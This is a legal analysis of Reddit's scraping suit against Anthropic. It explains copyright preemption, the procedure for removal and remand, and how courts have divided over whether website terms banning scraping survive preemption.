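# Copyright preemption of scraping claims: Reddit v. Anthropic compared with X Corp. v. Bright Data and other rulings

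## The dispute and the law a reader needs to follow it

*Reddit v. Anthropic* is a California lawsuit over scraping, which means using automated software to collect material from a website in bulk. Reddit, an online discussion platform, sued the AI company Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped its users' posts and trained the chatbot Claude on them. Reddit sued under California contract, tort and unfair competition law rather than for copyright infringement. It relies heavily on its User Agreement, which restricts automated access to the site and commercial use of its contents. Anthropic's main argument so far has been preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law. Anthropic argues that Reddit is complaining about copying, and that the federal Copyright Act governs copying.

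Two judges of the US District Court for the Northern District of California have given apparently opposite answers on whether a platform may use state law against scrapers, but they were answering different legal questions at different stages of a lawsuit. In the earlier case, X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued Bright Data, which extracts public data from websites and sells tools for doing so. In the court's *Order Dismissing Complaint*, from May 2024, Judge William Alsup held that copyright law blocks X Corp.'s attempt to enforce its anti-scraping terms. On 30 March 2026, Judge Trina Thompson held that copyright law does not displace any of Reddit's five claims against Anthropic, and she sent the case back to the state court where Reddit had filed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026). Both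 platforms had terms that banned scraping and left the copyright in posts with the users who wrote them.

### What Reddit alleges

Reddit launched in 2005. According to its *Plaintiff's Notice of Motion and Motion to Remand Improperly Removed Action* (2025), over 100 million people use it each day, in hundreds of thousands of communities called subreddits. They write under pseudonyms and vote each other's posts up or down. The result is a very large collection of ordinary human conversation, already sorted for quality by readers, which is useful to companies training language models.

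The account of what Anthropic did with that material comes only from Reddit. In late September, Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on their merits.

Reddit alleges that the training began by December 2021. It cites a research paper from that month in which more than thirty Anthropic engineers, researchers and founders described using Reddit comments to build a preference model, a system that learns to tell better responses from worse ones. The researchers paired sequences of comments and treated the sequence whose last comment had more upvotes as the better one. By Reddit's account, they prepared 1.1 million pairs this way, plus 11,000 for testing, and listed over fifty subreddits as having the highest-quality data. This is the best-supported part of Reddit's account because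 it comes from Anthropic's own publication. However, the passages Reddit quotes show only that the researchers trained on the comments, not how they obtained them or what later went into the commercial versions of Claude.

For its claims about the commercial product, Reddit relies partly on a statement generated by Claude that its training data included Reddit. The scraping lawyer McCarthy (2025) described this statement as an admission in *Reddit Challenges Anthropic’s Scraping to Create Generative AI Models (Guest Blog Post)*. It is weak evidence, because a language model can generate a plausible account of its training data without any record of what the data contained.

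Reddit's most publicized allegation concerns a public statement by Anthropic. In July 2024, after Reddit's chief executive accused Anthropic of exploiting Reddit's content, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that Reddit had been on the company's block list since mid-May and that Anthropic had added no Reddit addresses since then to its crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, usually by following links. Reddit says its audit logs show that Anthropic's bots accessed the site more than 100,000 times in the months that followed. *Reddit Sues Anthropic, Says AI Company Exploited User Data* (Ghaffary, 2025) reports the same figure as a count of attempts, which does not show how many pages the bots obtained or whether any of them reached a training set. If the logs are accurate, they are stronger evidence that the July statement was false than of what Claude was trained on.

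Reddit also alleges that Anthropic scraped its site in defiance of its robots.txt file, although Anthropic had said publicly that it honours such files. Website operators use robots.txt to tell bots which parts of a site to avoid, but the file cannot block them. According to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*, Reddit's file stated before May 2024 that it was meant for search engines. Reddit backed the file with technical measures, including limits on requests from each internet address and software for detecting abnormal traffic.

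The version of Reddit's User Agreement that took effect in September 2024 gives conditional permission to crawl the site within the limits of robots.txt, but prohibits scraping without Reddit's prior written consent. It also forbids anyone to "commercially exploit" the service or its content without a written agreement. The agreement opens by stating that anyone who accesses the site agrees to its terms, and Reddit argues on that basis that Anthropic accepted them each time one of its bots visited. Reddit's allegations go back almost three years before this version took effect, so a court would also have to look at earlier versions.

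Google and OpenAI have both signed licences with Reddit, which says Anthropic refused to. The licences require the licensee to connect to Reddit's Compliance API, which sends a notice whenever a user deletes a post so that the licensee can delete its copy. Reddit alleges that without this connection Anthropic has no way to honour deletions, so deleted posts may survive in its servers and models. The complaint is serious, but the API has limits, because removing a post's influence from a model already trained on it is much harder than deleting the post from a stored data set. Google and OpenAI face the same difficulty as Anthropic.

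Every bot request costs Reddit money, because the company pays outside networks by volume to deliver its pages. Reddit also claims lost licensing revenue. In its complaint, it puts Anthropic's gain at "tens of billions of dollars", according to The Star's *Reddit sues AI startup Anthropic for allegedly using data without permission* (2025), and asks for restitution, punitive damages and an injunction against commercial use of Reddit content. PPC Land reports that Reddit also wants Anthropic to withdraw from commercial use any technology derived from that content, which could include Claude.

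Reddit turns these facts into five claims under California law:

- Breach of contract: Anthropic accepted the User Agreement and broke it by scraping posts and exploiting them commercially.
- Unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit unfairly obtained at the plaintiff's expense: Anthropic took for nothing what its competitors pay for.
- Trespass to chattels, a tort claim for interfering with another's movable property: Anthropic's bots used up capacity on Reddit's servers without permission.
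- Tortious interference with contract: Anthropic knowingly hindered Reddit from keeping its privacy promises to users.
- Unfair competition, under section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code: Anthropic's conduct was unlawful and unfair, and its public statements about scraping were deceptive.

Reddit pleads unjust enrichment as an alternative to the contract claim, in case a court finds that the User Agreement never bound Anthropic.

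### Anthropic's response

When Reddit sued, Anthropic said it disagreed with the claims and would defend itself "vigorously", Ghaffary reported. On 3 July 2025 Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that copyright law preempts the contract, unjust enrichment and interference claims and parts of the unfair competition claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit’s AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025). It did not make that argument about the trespass to chattels claim. The companies failed to settle in mediation on 1 August, and at the end of the month Reddit asked the federal court to return the case to state court.

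Anthropic set out its core position in its opposition to that request. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025) quotes it as calling Reddit's allegation a "quintessential" copyright claim, pleaded in contract and tort only because Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts. The argument has real force, because much of Reddit's complaint is that Anthropic copied and used text that anyone with a browser can read. Congress gave the right to object to copying to authors and those who acquire rights from them, and on this view a website cannot give itself a similar right by posting terms. Anthropic made the same argument after the case returned to state court. The Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026) reports that at a hearing in August 2026 it contended that all of Reddit's claims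 ultimately rest on the copying of publicly available content.

Anthropic has not conceded that a contract exists. At the federal hearing in March 2026, its counsel called Reddit's theory "an allegation of a bargain", Rijo reported. The lawyer did agree with Judge Thompson that the User Agreement allows bots to enter the site but not to scrape it.

Reddit answers that the case has nothing to do with copyright. It argues that whether Anthropic may steal books from a bookshop is a separate question from whether it may train a model on books it lawfully acquired. Reddit wants a court to look at how Anthropic took the content, but by comparing scraping to theft, Reddit assumes that the taking was wrongful, which is the point in dispute. A thief leaves the shop with one book fewer, whereas Reddit's servers send a copy of a public page to whoever requests it and keep the original. Whether such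 a request wrongs Reddit depends on whether its terms bind the visitor and whether state law may enforce them.

### Who owns the posts

Under the User Agreement, people who post on Reddit keep whatever ownership rights they have in what they write. They give Reddit a licence, and a very broad one. It lasts for ever, covers the whole world, and lets Reddit copy, adapt, distribute and display the posts and pass those permissions on to its partners. In 2024 Reddit added a sentence giving the training of AI models as an example of what the licence covers. But the licence is also non-exclusive. Someone who has published a story on Reddit remains free to give the same permission to anybody else, Anthropic included. X's terms divide the rights in the same way, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Can You Prevent AI From Scraping Your Website Data?*

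That arrangement makes an infringement suit hard for Reddit. The Copyright Act allows the owner of an exclusive right in a work to sue an infringer, but a non-exclusive licensee only has permission to use the work and no right to exclude others. Skadden (2024) reported similar reasoning in the Bright Data ruling, which said that X Corp. would hold greater rights than the Copyright Act gives it if it could stop others from using its users' posts. The people who could sue over Reddit posts are mostly the scattered, pseudonymous users who wrote them, and some of their comments may be too short for copyright to protect. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer who spoke to Bloomberg Law, thought that Reddit was avoiding a pure copyright fight because such claims are harder to prove.

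Reddit could in principle rewrite its terms to take ownership of users' posts, or an exclusive licence to them. X Corp. had not done so, and Judge Alsup's explanation, as Courthouse News reported it, was that the change would endanger the company's safe harbours, which protect a platform from civil liability for publishing what other people post. He was writing about X, but any platform built on users' contributions has the same incentive. Leaving ownership with users also leaves responsibility with them, but it puts the platform in a weak position when somebody else copies the posts.

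Reddit may hold some copyright of its own. In its separate New York suit against the AI company Perplexity and the scraping firm SerpApi, a federal judge found that Reddit had adequately alleged copyright protection for itself as well as for its users' content, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026). A platform can own the copyright in text that its employees write, and sometimes in an original selection or arrangement of other people's material. Copyright in a selection or arrangement does not cover the individual posts in it, which Reddit says are what Anthropic wanted.

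### Exclusive rights and the three kinds of preemption

Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives a copyright owner the exclusive rights to reproduce the work, prepare new works based on it, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it publicly. For sound recordings, there is also a right over digital audio transmission. Anyone else needs permission unless an exception applies. AI companies rely chiefly on fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement but not to breach of contract, so a company with an excellent fair use argument could still lose to a platform that sues on its terms of use. Both sides therefore care a great deal about whether Reddit's state claims survive.

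Section 301 prevents states from running their own copyright systems alongside the federal one. It preempts a state claim if the work falls within the subject matter of copyright and the state-law right asserted is "equivalent to any of the exclusive rights" of copyright. The subject matter requirement depends on the kind of work, not on who owns it, so Section 301 can defeat a plaintiff who has no copyright to sue on. A platform may therefore have no copyright claim, because its users hold the copyright, and no equivalent state claim, because the statute bars it.

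Anthropic would say that the system should work this way because the right to object belongs to the users. Reddit can avoid preemption by showing that each of its claims has an extra element, something the claim requires beyond copying that makes it qualitatively different from infringement. It points to the promises in the User Agreement, the burden on its servers and its privacy duties to users. Some of its contractual restrictions are closer to copyright than others. The User Agreement forbids visitors to distribute Reddit's content or prepare derivative works from it, acts that section 106 also reserves to the copyright owner. The ban on automated collection has no obvious equivalent in the statute.

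Preemption under section 301 is called express preemption because Congress wrote it into the Act. Courts also recognise conflict preemption, which applies when enforcing a state claim would obstruct the purposes of federal law, even if the state right is not equivalent to anything in copyright. According to JD Supra, the Bright Data ruling rested mainly on this second ground. Complete preemption is a separate, rare doctrine about which court may hear a case, under which a judge treats a claim pleaded under state law as though it were a federal claim.

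| Kind of preemption | The question it asks | When a defendant raises it | What follows if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | Is the work of a kind that copyright covers, and is the state right equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights? | As a defence in either state or federal court, for example on a motion to dismiss or on a demurrer, California's version of that motion | The state claim fails |
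| Conflict | Would enforcing the state claim obstruct the purposes of copyright law, even if the rights are not equivalent? | As a defence, at the same points | The state claim fails |
| Complete | Has federal law taken over this type of claim so fully that the claim counts as federal from the start? | On removal, when the defendant moves the case to federal court, or in opposing remand, its return to state court | The federal court keeps the case and treats the claim as a federal one |

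A win for Anthropic on complete preemption would not by itself have ended Reddit's lawsuit, but it would have left Reddit in federal court with what amounted to a copyright claim over posts it mostly does not own. Adam Eisgrau of the Chamber of Progress, a group backed by large technology companies, told Bloomberg Law that the federal court would be right to keep the case "just long enough to dismiss it". X Corp. had lost before Judge Alsup on a motion to dismiss, where conflict preemption was available as a defence. Judge Thompson was deciding whether to remand Reddit's case to state court, and Anthropic needed to show complete preemption to prevent that.

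## Why the federal court could decide only where the case belonged

A federal court may hear only the kinds of cases that the Constitution and Congress have assigned to it. When a defendant removes a lawsuit from state court, the federal judge must confirm that the court has power over the case before ruling on anything else. Without that power, the judge must send the case back, however weak the plaintiff's claims look. Judge Thompson therefore could not have dismissed Reddit's case unless Anthropic first showed that it belonged in federal court.

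### Anthropic's way into federal court

Most private lawsuits reach federal court by one of two routes. One is diversity of citizenship, which covers disputes over more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. A company is a citizen of both the state that chartered it and the state where it has its principal place of business. According to Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025), Reddit and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations based in San Francisco, so diversity was unavailable.

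Anthropic therefore needed the other route, a claim that arises under federal law. Under the well-pleaded complaint rule, judges decide whether a claim does so by reading the plaintiff's own statement of its claims and ignoring any defence the defendant might raise. Reddit's complaint contained five California claims and no federal one. In *Royal Canin U.S.A. v. Wullschleger*, a 2025 decision that Reddit cites, the Supreme Court reaffirmed that a plaintiff may plead only state claims in order to stay in state court.

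Preemption is ordinarily a defence, so it does not let a defendant move a case from state to federal court, even if both sides agree that it is the only real question in the case. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Caterpillar v. Williams* (1987) that if a defendant could move a case by raising federal law, the plaintiff "would be master of nothing". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial judges in California, applied the same principle in *Hunter v. Philip Morris* (2009). Anthropic could therefore have a winning preemption argument and still have no right to make it to a federal judge.

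A judge applied the same rule to Google in another AI case. *Greene v. Google LLC* (Hussain, 2026) describes a suit alleging that Google had used AI to misappropriate the plaintiff's voice. The judge sent the case back to state court because Google had not shown that the claims concerned the subject matter of copyright, and noted that plaintiffs may plead selectively to avoid federal court. The judge did not rule on Google's pending motion to dismiss.

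### The exception for complete preemption

Anthropic relied on an exception to these rules. The leading case is *Beneficial National Bank v. Anderson* (2003). Twenty-six taxpayers had pledged their expected tax refunds to get short-term loans. They sued the bank in an Alabama court, under Alabama law, for charging excessive interest, and their complaint did not mention federal law. The bank removed the case to federal court anyway, and the Supreme Court held that it could.

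The Court relied on sections 85 and 86 of the National Bank Act. Section 85 limits the interest that a national bank may charge. If the bank had kept within the limit, section 85 would have defeated the state claims, but only as a defence, which would not have justified removal. Section 86 sets out the remedies and procedures for a usury claim against a national bank, and the Court had long read the Act as providing the only such claim. The Court therefore concluded that there was "no such thing as a state-law claim of usury against a national bank", so the borrowers' claim was federal whatever they called it.

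Justice Scalia dissented. In his view, an invalid state claim does not become a federal one, so the state court should dismiss it. The federal government had defended removal as a safeguard against a state court mistakenly letting such a claim proceed. Scalia accepted that this could happen but did not think the risk justified the exception. Anthropic faces the same risk now that a California judge will decide its preemption defence.

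The exception is narrow. Later in 2003 the Ninth Circuit counted only three statutes to which the Supreme Court had applied it, on labour contracts, employee benefits and usury by national banks. The Copyright Act was not among them, though there is a respectable argument for adding it. Section 301 places rights equivalent to copyright exclusively under federal law, and the Act provides its own claim and remedies for infringement. Crowell & Moring notes that federal courts also have exclusive jurisdiction over infringement suits. Bloomberg Law reported that Anthropic's opposition to remand cited several courts, including the Northern District of California, that had already found state claims completely preempted where the rights claimed were not qualitatively different from copyright.

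The comparison with the usury case is imperfect because the Alabama borrowers still had a federal claim to pursue after removal, whereas Reddit mostly could not have sued for infringement.

According to Reddit, the Ninth Circuit has not decided whether the Copyright Act can completely preempt a state claim. Without a ruling, district judges in the circuit have used the two-part test for express preemption under section 301, which courts also apply when a defendant raises preemption as a defence.

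Borrowing the test lets a judge skip the question in *Beneficial*, which was whether Congress had made a federal claim the only one available. Once Judge Thompson found that Reddit's claims were not equivalent to copyright, Anthropic had lost on jurisdiction, whether or not the Copyright Act can ever completely preempt a state claim. The borrowed test also makes a ruling about jurisdiction look like a ruling on the defence. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) summarises the decision as a holding that the Copyright Act does not preempt Reddit's claims. That accurately describes her reasoning, but she was applying the test to decide which court should hear the case.

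### How doubt counted against Anthropic

A defendant that removes a case has to prove that the federal court may hear it. In *Gaus v. Miles* (1992), the Ninth Circuit described a "strong presumption" against removal and told judges to reject jurisdiction if they have any doubt about it. Judge Thompson's order cites the same standard, Rijo reported.

On a motion to remand, then, the court resolves a close question in the plaintiff's favour. A judge who thought Anthropic's argument slightly better, but was unsure, would still have had to return the case to state court. The state judge has no reason to apply this presumption when deciding the preemption defence, because a California court can clearly hear a claim for breach of contract. Judge Thompson did not present the question as close, but her ruling is still weaker evidence of how the defence will fare than a ruling on the defence itself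 would be.

She also had little evidence. When a party argues in a motion that copyright law does not completely preempt the claims, a judge considers the complaint and the notice of removal, and Reddit cited a decision that excludes evidence produced later. Reddit's account of its audit logs was still only an allegation. No witness had explained how Anthropic's bots reached the site or what anyone at the company knew about the User Agreement.

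Anthropic argued that copyright law completely preempted four of Reddit's five claims, but the rules required it to succeed on only one. A federal court with power over one claim can usually hear related state claims too, under supplemental jurisdiction. This would have allowed the court to keep even the trespass claim, which Anthropic agreed was not preempted.

Reddit asked the court not to use that power. It pointed to *Yu v. ByteDance* (2023), in which Judge Susan Illston of the same federal district found some claims preempted. The plaintiff chose not to replace them with a federal copyright claim, and Illston then declined to keep the remaining state claims. Under that approach, Anthropic could have defeated part of Reddit's case in federal court and still had to fight the rest in state court.

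### Why Judge Alsup's theory could not support removal

Anthropic's notice of removal cited Judge Alsup's ruling against X Corp., the most helpful precedent Anthropic had on platform terms. But that ruling rested on conflict preemption, which the Ninth Circuit had long held cannot give a federal court jurisdiction.

In *ARCO v. Montana*, a company facing possible liability under the federal environmental cleanup statute had sued in state court to obtain cleanup documents from Montana, according to ELR's case summary, *ARCO Envtl. Remediation, L.L.C. v. Department of Health & Envtl. Quality* (2000). The Ninth Circuit accepted that the federal statute might provide a conflict preemption defence, but held that such a defence "does not confer federal jurisdiction over the case". Reddit quoted this passage in response to Anthropic's reliance on Alsup.

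The holding follows from the difference between defeating a state claim and turning it into a federal one. Judge Alsup's theory can apply even when the platform's right is unlike any right in copyright, so a defendant that relies on it shows at most that a contract claim should fail, not that the plaintiff is really suing for infringement.

*ARCO* bound Judge Thompson, so she could not have used Alsup's reasoning to keep Reddit's case even if she had agreed with all of it. Her remand order therefore did not reject his theory, and Anthropic can still raise conflict preemption in state court.

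Anthropic also could not have added a separate basis for federal jurisdiction to its notice of removal after the thirty-day period for removal had ended. The Ninth Circuit's *City of Oakland* (2020) cites *ARCO* for this rule. The energy companies in *City of Oakland* lost the chance to argue that maritime law gave the court jurisdiction because they had left that argument out of their notices.

### From removal to remand

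The dispute over the forum took almost nine months. On 3 July 2025, the day Anthropic removed the case, both companies asked the court to pause it for mediation, and the court stayed it until 15 August. After the mediation on 1 August failed, the parties proposed a schedule for arguing about remand. Reddit filed its motion on 29 August, and Anthropic filed its opposition on 16 September.

The case was then before Judge Illston, who had already held in *Yu v. ByteDance* that copyright law did not preempt allegations about scraping competitors' websites in breach of their terms. Reddit's motion proposed a hearing before her on 10 October, but Judge Thompson eventually ruled instead. On 20 March 2026 she issued a tentative ruling for Reddit, a draft decision that lets the parties address her reasoning at the hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit's Bid to Remand Anthropic Scraping Suit Has Tentative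 Nod* (2026) reported that she distinguished Reddit's claims from copyright because Reddit accused Anthropic of breaking its rules and exploiting users' personal data without consent.

At the hearing on 24 March, Anthropic had to persuade the judge that the ban on scraping amounted to a ban on copying. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Primed to Remand Reddit’s Anthropic AI Scraping Suit* (2026) reported that she pressed Anthropic's lawyer, Ragesh Tangri, on this point and seemed reluctant to change her mind. She signed the final order on Saturday 28 March, and the court entered it on Monday 30 March.

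In the tentative ruling, as quoted in MLex's *Reddit scraping suit against Anthropic belongs in state court* (2026), Judge Thompson wrote that each claim arose from "alleged violations" of restrictions on access and other duties. Her final order, as Rijo quotes it, makes a small change by omitting the word "alleged". She also wrote that the court "finds" that the User Agreement binds Anthropic. Nothing that happened between the two versions could have proved those facts, since the judge had heard legal argument but no witnesses.

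### What the remand order settled

Anthropic had almost no chance of overturning the remand order. Under section 1447(d) of title 28 of the US Code, such an order "is not reviewable on appeal or otherwise". The text, reproduced in FindLaw's *Procedure after removal generally*, makes exceptions only for cases removed under two other sections, which cover suits against federal officers and certain civil rights cases. The Supreme Court has read the bar more narrowly than its wording suggests, for instance by allowing review when a judge remanded a case because the court was too busy. But the bar applies in full when a judge remands for lack of jurisdiction, as Judge Thompson did.

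The leading authority on what a remand order decides is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kircher et al. v. Putnam Funds Trust et al* (2006). Investors had sued mutual funds in Illinois state courts under state law. The funds moved the cases to federal court, arguing that a federal securities statute barred the claims. A federal judge sent the cases back because he read the statute as not covering people who had only held their shares. The Supreme Court later rejected that reading in a different case, so the remand orders appeared to rest on a legal mistake. In *Kircher*, the Court still held that the funds could not appeal, because section 1447(d) bars review however plain the error.

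The Court then explained that this was fair to the funds because they could make the same argument again in state court, which was "perfectly free to reject the remanding court's reasoning". A party is not normally bound by a ruling that it could not appeal. The state court could decide differently even though the federal judge had already ruled on the same question, because "it is only the forum designation that is conclusive".

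That resolves the main uncertainty created by the borrowed section 301 test. Judge Thompson's reasoning on jurisdiction overlaps almost completely with the defence of express preemption, but under *Kircher* it does not bind the California court. Her statement that the User Agreement binds Anthropic should not bind that court either, since Anthropic could not appeal the finding.

*Kircher* concerned securities law, but state courts can also decide preemption defences based on copyright law. Federal courts have exclusive jurisdiction over copyright suits, but a state judge who decides such a defence is not hearing a copyright suit. California courts already do this. In *Kabehie v. Zoland* (2002), for example, a state appeals court considered whether copyright law preempted contract claims.

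Reddit can still cite the order in state court as a detailed federal opinion in its favour, and the California judge may find it convincing. If the California courts reject Anthropic's preemption defence in a final judgment, Anthropic can ask the US Supreme Court to review that decision.

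## The extra element test and the courts' division over contracts

The California judge now hearing Reddit's case can decide the express preemption defence afresh. Courts agree on the basic test but disagree about how it applies to contracts, so Reddit's contract claim may depend on which line of decisions the judge follows.

Section 301 preempts a state claim only if the work is copyright subject matter and the right asserted is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights. According to Loeb & Loeb, Judge Thompson found that Reddit's content was copyright subject matter but that the state-law rights Reddit asserted were not equivalent to copyright.

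Website owners rarely avoid preemption by arguing that their material falls outside the subject matter of copyright. In *Best Carpet Values, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that a commercial website may qualify for copyright protection even though the Copyright Act does not mention websites. Section 301 also covers material that copyright does not protect. In *ML Genius Holdings LLC v. Google LLC* (2022), the lyrics website Genius argued that its transcriptions were too unoriginal for copyright, but the Second Circuit held that section 301 applied to them anyway. Otherwise, states could restrict material that Congress had left free for anyone to use. Reddit therefore would not avoid preemption by showing that many of its users' comments are too short to protect.

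Most disputes are about equivalence. A state right is equivalent to copyright if copying, adapting, distributing, performing or displaying the work would be enough to violate it. An extra element does not always prevent equivalence. The Second Circuit does not count proof that the defendant knew about or intended the copying, because that only narrows the claim. Misrepresentation counts in California. In *Kabehie v. Zoland* (2002), Justice Grignon let a fraud claim over music rights proceed because the plaintiff alleged that the sellers had lied about what they owned.

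### A ban on copying and a ban on bots

Suppose a website's terms ban both copying its text and sending bots to its server. A scraper that downloads a million posts violates both bans. Someone who copies a post by hand violates only the ban on copying, and a bot that checks whether the site is online without saving anything violates only the ban on bots.

The ban on copying closely matches what section 301 preempts, because the text is copyright subject matter and copying it is enough to break the promise. The only possible extra element is the defendant's promise itself, and courts disagree about whether that is enough.

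The ban on bots more plausibly adds an extra element because it depends on how a visitor reaches the site. Copyright law does not distinguish between copying by hand and copying by machine. A website might ban bots to save server capacity or protect its users' privacy, regardless of what text the bots collect.

Anthropic can answer that a web page reaches a visitor only as a copy. Wallace describes Google's software as obtaining a copy of the page from the host's server and recreating it on the user's screen. If every automated visit makes a copy, a website could turn any ban on copying into a ban on access by rewording it.

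That answer is weak against a claim for the cost of serving bots but much stronger against a claim for the value of the text. Reddit makes both claims, but its demands for restitution and an injunction look more like attempts to enforce a ban on copying.

### The case for enforcing contracts

The best-known decision in favour of enforcement is the Seventh Circuit's *ProCD, Inc. v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which the court assumed copyright did not protect. It sold the database on disc to the public for about $150, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use, and charged businesses more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version and sold the data online for less than ProCD's commercial price. The licence appeared on screen whenever the software ran, and he could not continue without accepting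 it.

Judge Frank Easterbrook held that ProCD could enforce the licence. He wrote that copyright is "a right against the world", which restricts even people who have never dealt with the author, whereas a contract generally binds only its parties. Someone who found a ProCD disc in the street would not be bound by the licence, although copyright would still limit copying of the software on it.

Easterbrook also worried that if section 301 preempted such promises, other agreements would also become unenforceable. His examples included a customer who rents a videotape for home viewing and a law student who gets cheap access to a legal database on condition of using it only for study. The Seventh Circuit thought it absurd that either could ignore the agreement because it concerned information.

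Under this approach, a contract can forbid copying that copyright law permits. *Copyright and the Right to Scrape Data*, a post on the intellectual property blog Property, intangible, gives the example of *Bowers v. Baystate*. In that case, the Federal Circuit enforced a licence that banned reverse engineering, which copyright law generally treats as fair use.

The Ninth Circuit leans the same way, but none of its four main decisions enforced a promise simply not to copy. In *Grosso v. Miramax* (2004), a writer claimed that a film company had used ideas from his screenplay without paying. The court later explained in *Montz v. Pilgrim Films* (2011) that such a claim requires both sides to expect payment for use of the idea, and that this shared expectation is the extra element. In *Altera v. Clear Logic* (2005), a chipmaker's software licence allowed customers to use the files the software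 produced only with the chipmaker's own chips. A competitor persuaded customers to send it those files, and the court let the chipmaker sue for interference because the licence restricted use of the files, not copying of the software.

*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) is closer to Reddit's case. The terms of the online game World of Warcraft prohibited bots that play automatically, and Reddit cites the decision for its holding that copyright law did not preempt that ban. The court wrote that section 301 "usually does not affect private contracts". The decision is good authority for a ban on bots as such, but the bots in *MDY* only played a game. Scrapers use bots to collect text, so Anthropic can argue that a ban on scraping is much closer to a ban on copying.

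The most useful sentence for Reddit comes from *Ryan v. Editions Limited West* (2015), where the Ninth Circuit said that a contract claim "generally possesses the extra element" needed to survive preemption. The dispute was about lawyers' fees. The artist Victoria Ryan had won an infringement claim against a publisher of her work, but she had registered her copyright too late to recover her fees under the Copyright Act, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Ryan v. Editions Limited West, Inc* (2015). A clause in her publishing contract entitled her to them. Judge Hawkins, in *Ryan v. Editions Ltd*, described the question as one of first impression, and the court enforced the clause. A promise to pay the winner's lawyers is very different from a right to stop copying, so the court could have reached the same result without a rule as broad as the sentence Reddit quotes.

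According to Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024), Judge Alsup also cited *Ryan* when he ruled for a scraper, Bright Data, against X Corp. He cited it for the distinction between express and conflict preemption.

### Courts that look at what the promise forbids

Other courts think a plaintiff should not avoid section 301 merely by putting a ban on copying into a contract. An early example is the Sixth Circuit's decision in *Wrench v. Taco Bell* (2001). Two men had pitched a cartoon chihuahua to the restaurant chain, which later ran advertisements featuring a chihuahua and did not pay them. They won on preemption because they alleged a promise to pay, and copyright includes no right to be paid for the use of a work. But the court added that a promise only to refrain from reproducing, performing, distributing or displaying a work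 would be preempted. Later defendants have relied on that limit.

The Second Circuit applied the limit to a website's terms in *ML Genius*, whose facts resemble Reddit's. Genius displayed lyrics that it licensed from music publishers and did not own. The law professor Rub explains in *Contractual Control over Information Goods after ML Genius v. Google* that Genius caught the copying by planting small mistakes in some lyrics. The mistakes then appeared in the boxes above Google's search results. Genius's terms prohibited commercial copying, so it sued Google and LyricFind, which supplied Google with lyrics, for breach of contract.

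Genius argued that its claim differed from copyright because it had to prove agreement and consideration, meaning something given in exchange for the promise, and because it could enforce the terms only against the other party to the contract. The court disagreed because it found that Genius wanted to protect the same control over reproduction that copyright gives. Genius also said it was protecting the labour and systems behind its transcriptions, but in its complaint it repeatedly accused the defendants of taking content. Reddit has pleaded more carefully, relying on more than the taking of content.

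Genius also sued in state court, and the defendants removed the case to federal court, as Anthropic did. The federal trial judge refused to send it back and dismissed it. Under Second Circuit precedent, a judge who finds that the Copyright Act completely preempts a claim must dismiss that claim. A platform that brings a contract claim like Reddit's in New York could therefore have the claim dismissed at the stage where Reddit won its return to state court.

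*ML Genius* is nevertheless a limited authority. The court issued it as a summary order, which does not bind later panels, and confined the holding to the facts Genius pleaded. The US Solicitor General thought the reasoning too broad. Rub agrees, because ordinary confidentiality agreements also restrict copying and distribution.

California's leading decision, *Kabehie*, is closer to *ML Genius* than to *ProCD*. A music company called Pars had bought exclusive rights to several albums. It sued the sellers for continuing to copy and market the music, and for failing to deliver some of the master recordings. Grignon held that copyright law preempted the contract claims that concerned only copying and selling, but not those based on the missing recordings. A contract claim survives if the promise creates a right that copyright does not, such as a right to payment or "any other independent covenant".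 Grignon also rejected Easterbrook's argument about parties and strangers. She reasoned that a promise not to copy that binds one person gives the same kind of protection as copyright, though narrower.

Reddit's return to state court makes *Kabehie* more important, because California trial judges generally have to follow published decisions of the state's appeals courts, while the Ninth Circuit's reading of a federal statute is only persuasive there. Anthropic had chosen federal court, but federal precedents favour Reddit more than California's do.

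*Kabehie* does not fit Reddit's facts perfectly. Grignon reasoned in part that someone who promises not to infringe has promised only what copyright law already required. That made sense for sellers who had transferred exclusive rights. If Anthropic's copying is fair use, however, a promise not to scrape requires much more of the company than copyright does, so Reddit could argue that the promise adds something new. But Grignon also adopted a treatise's view that a state right can be equivalent to copyright even when it is broader.

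Reddit would do better to argue that its limits on automated access are independent covenants. According to Reddit, a federal judge in the Northern District of California distinguished *Kabehie* on similar grounds in *Craigslist v. 3Taps* (2013), because Craigslist's terms controlled access to its website and how it could be used, and so were not a "bare substitute for copyright protection".

Justice Richard Mosk agreed with the result in *Kabehie* but not with the majority's approach to contracts. He thought that judging each promise separately was hard to do consistently and deprived people of state remedies for no clear benefit. He would have found preemption only where a court had to apply copyright law to work out the parties' contractual rights. Under that test, a claim for breaking a promise not to infringe copyright would be preempted, but a claim for breaking a promise not to copy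 a page, or not to send a bot to fetch it, could survive.

Rub counts more than 300 federal opinions on express preemption of contracts. He places the Fifth, Seventh, Eleventh and Federal Circuits with *ProCD* and the Second and Sixth against it, and says the Ninth leans towards *ProCD* less clearly. In June 2023 the Supreme Court refused to hear Genius's appeal, and no appellate decision from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the division.

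### Terms that bind every visitor

Easterbrook's argument is strongest when people outside the contract can still get the information. ProCD's competitors could compile the same telephone directories, so its licence took nothing out of the public domain. He called the licence "a simple two-party contract" and declined to hold that everything with the label "contract" is exempt from preemption under section 301.

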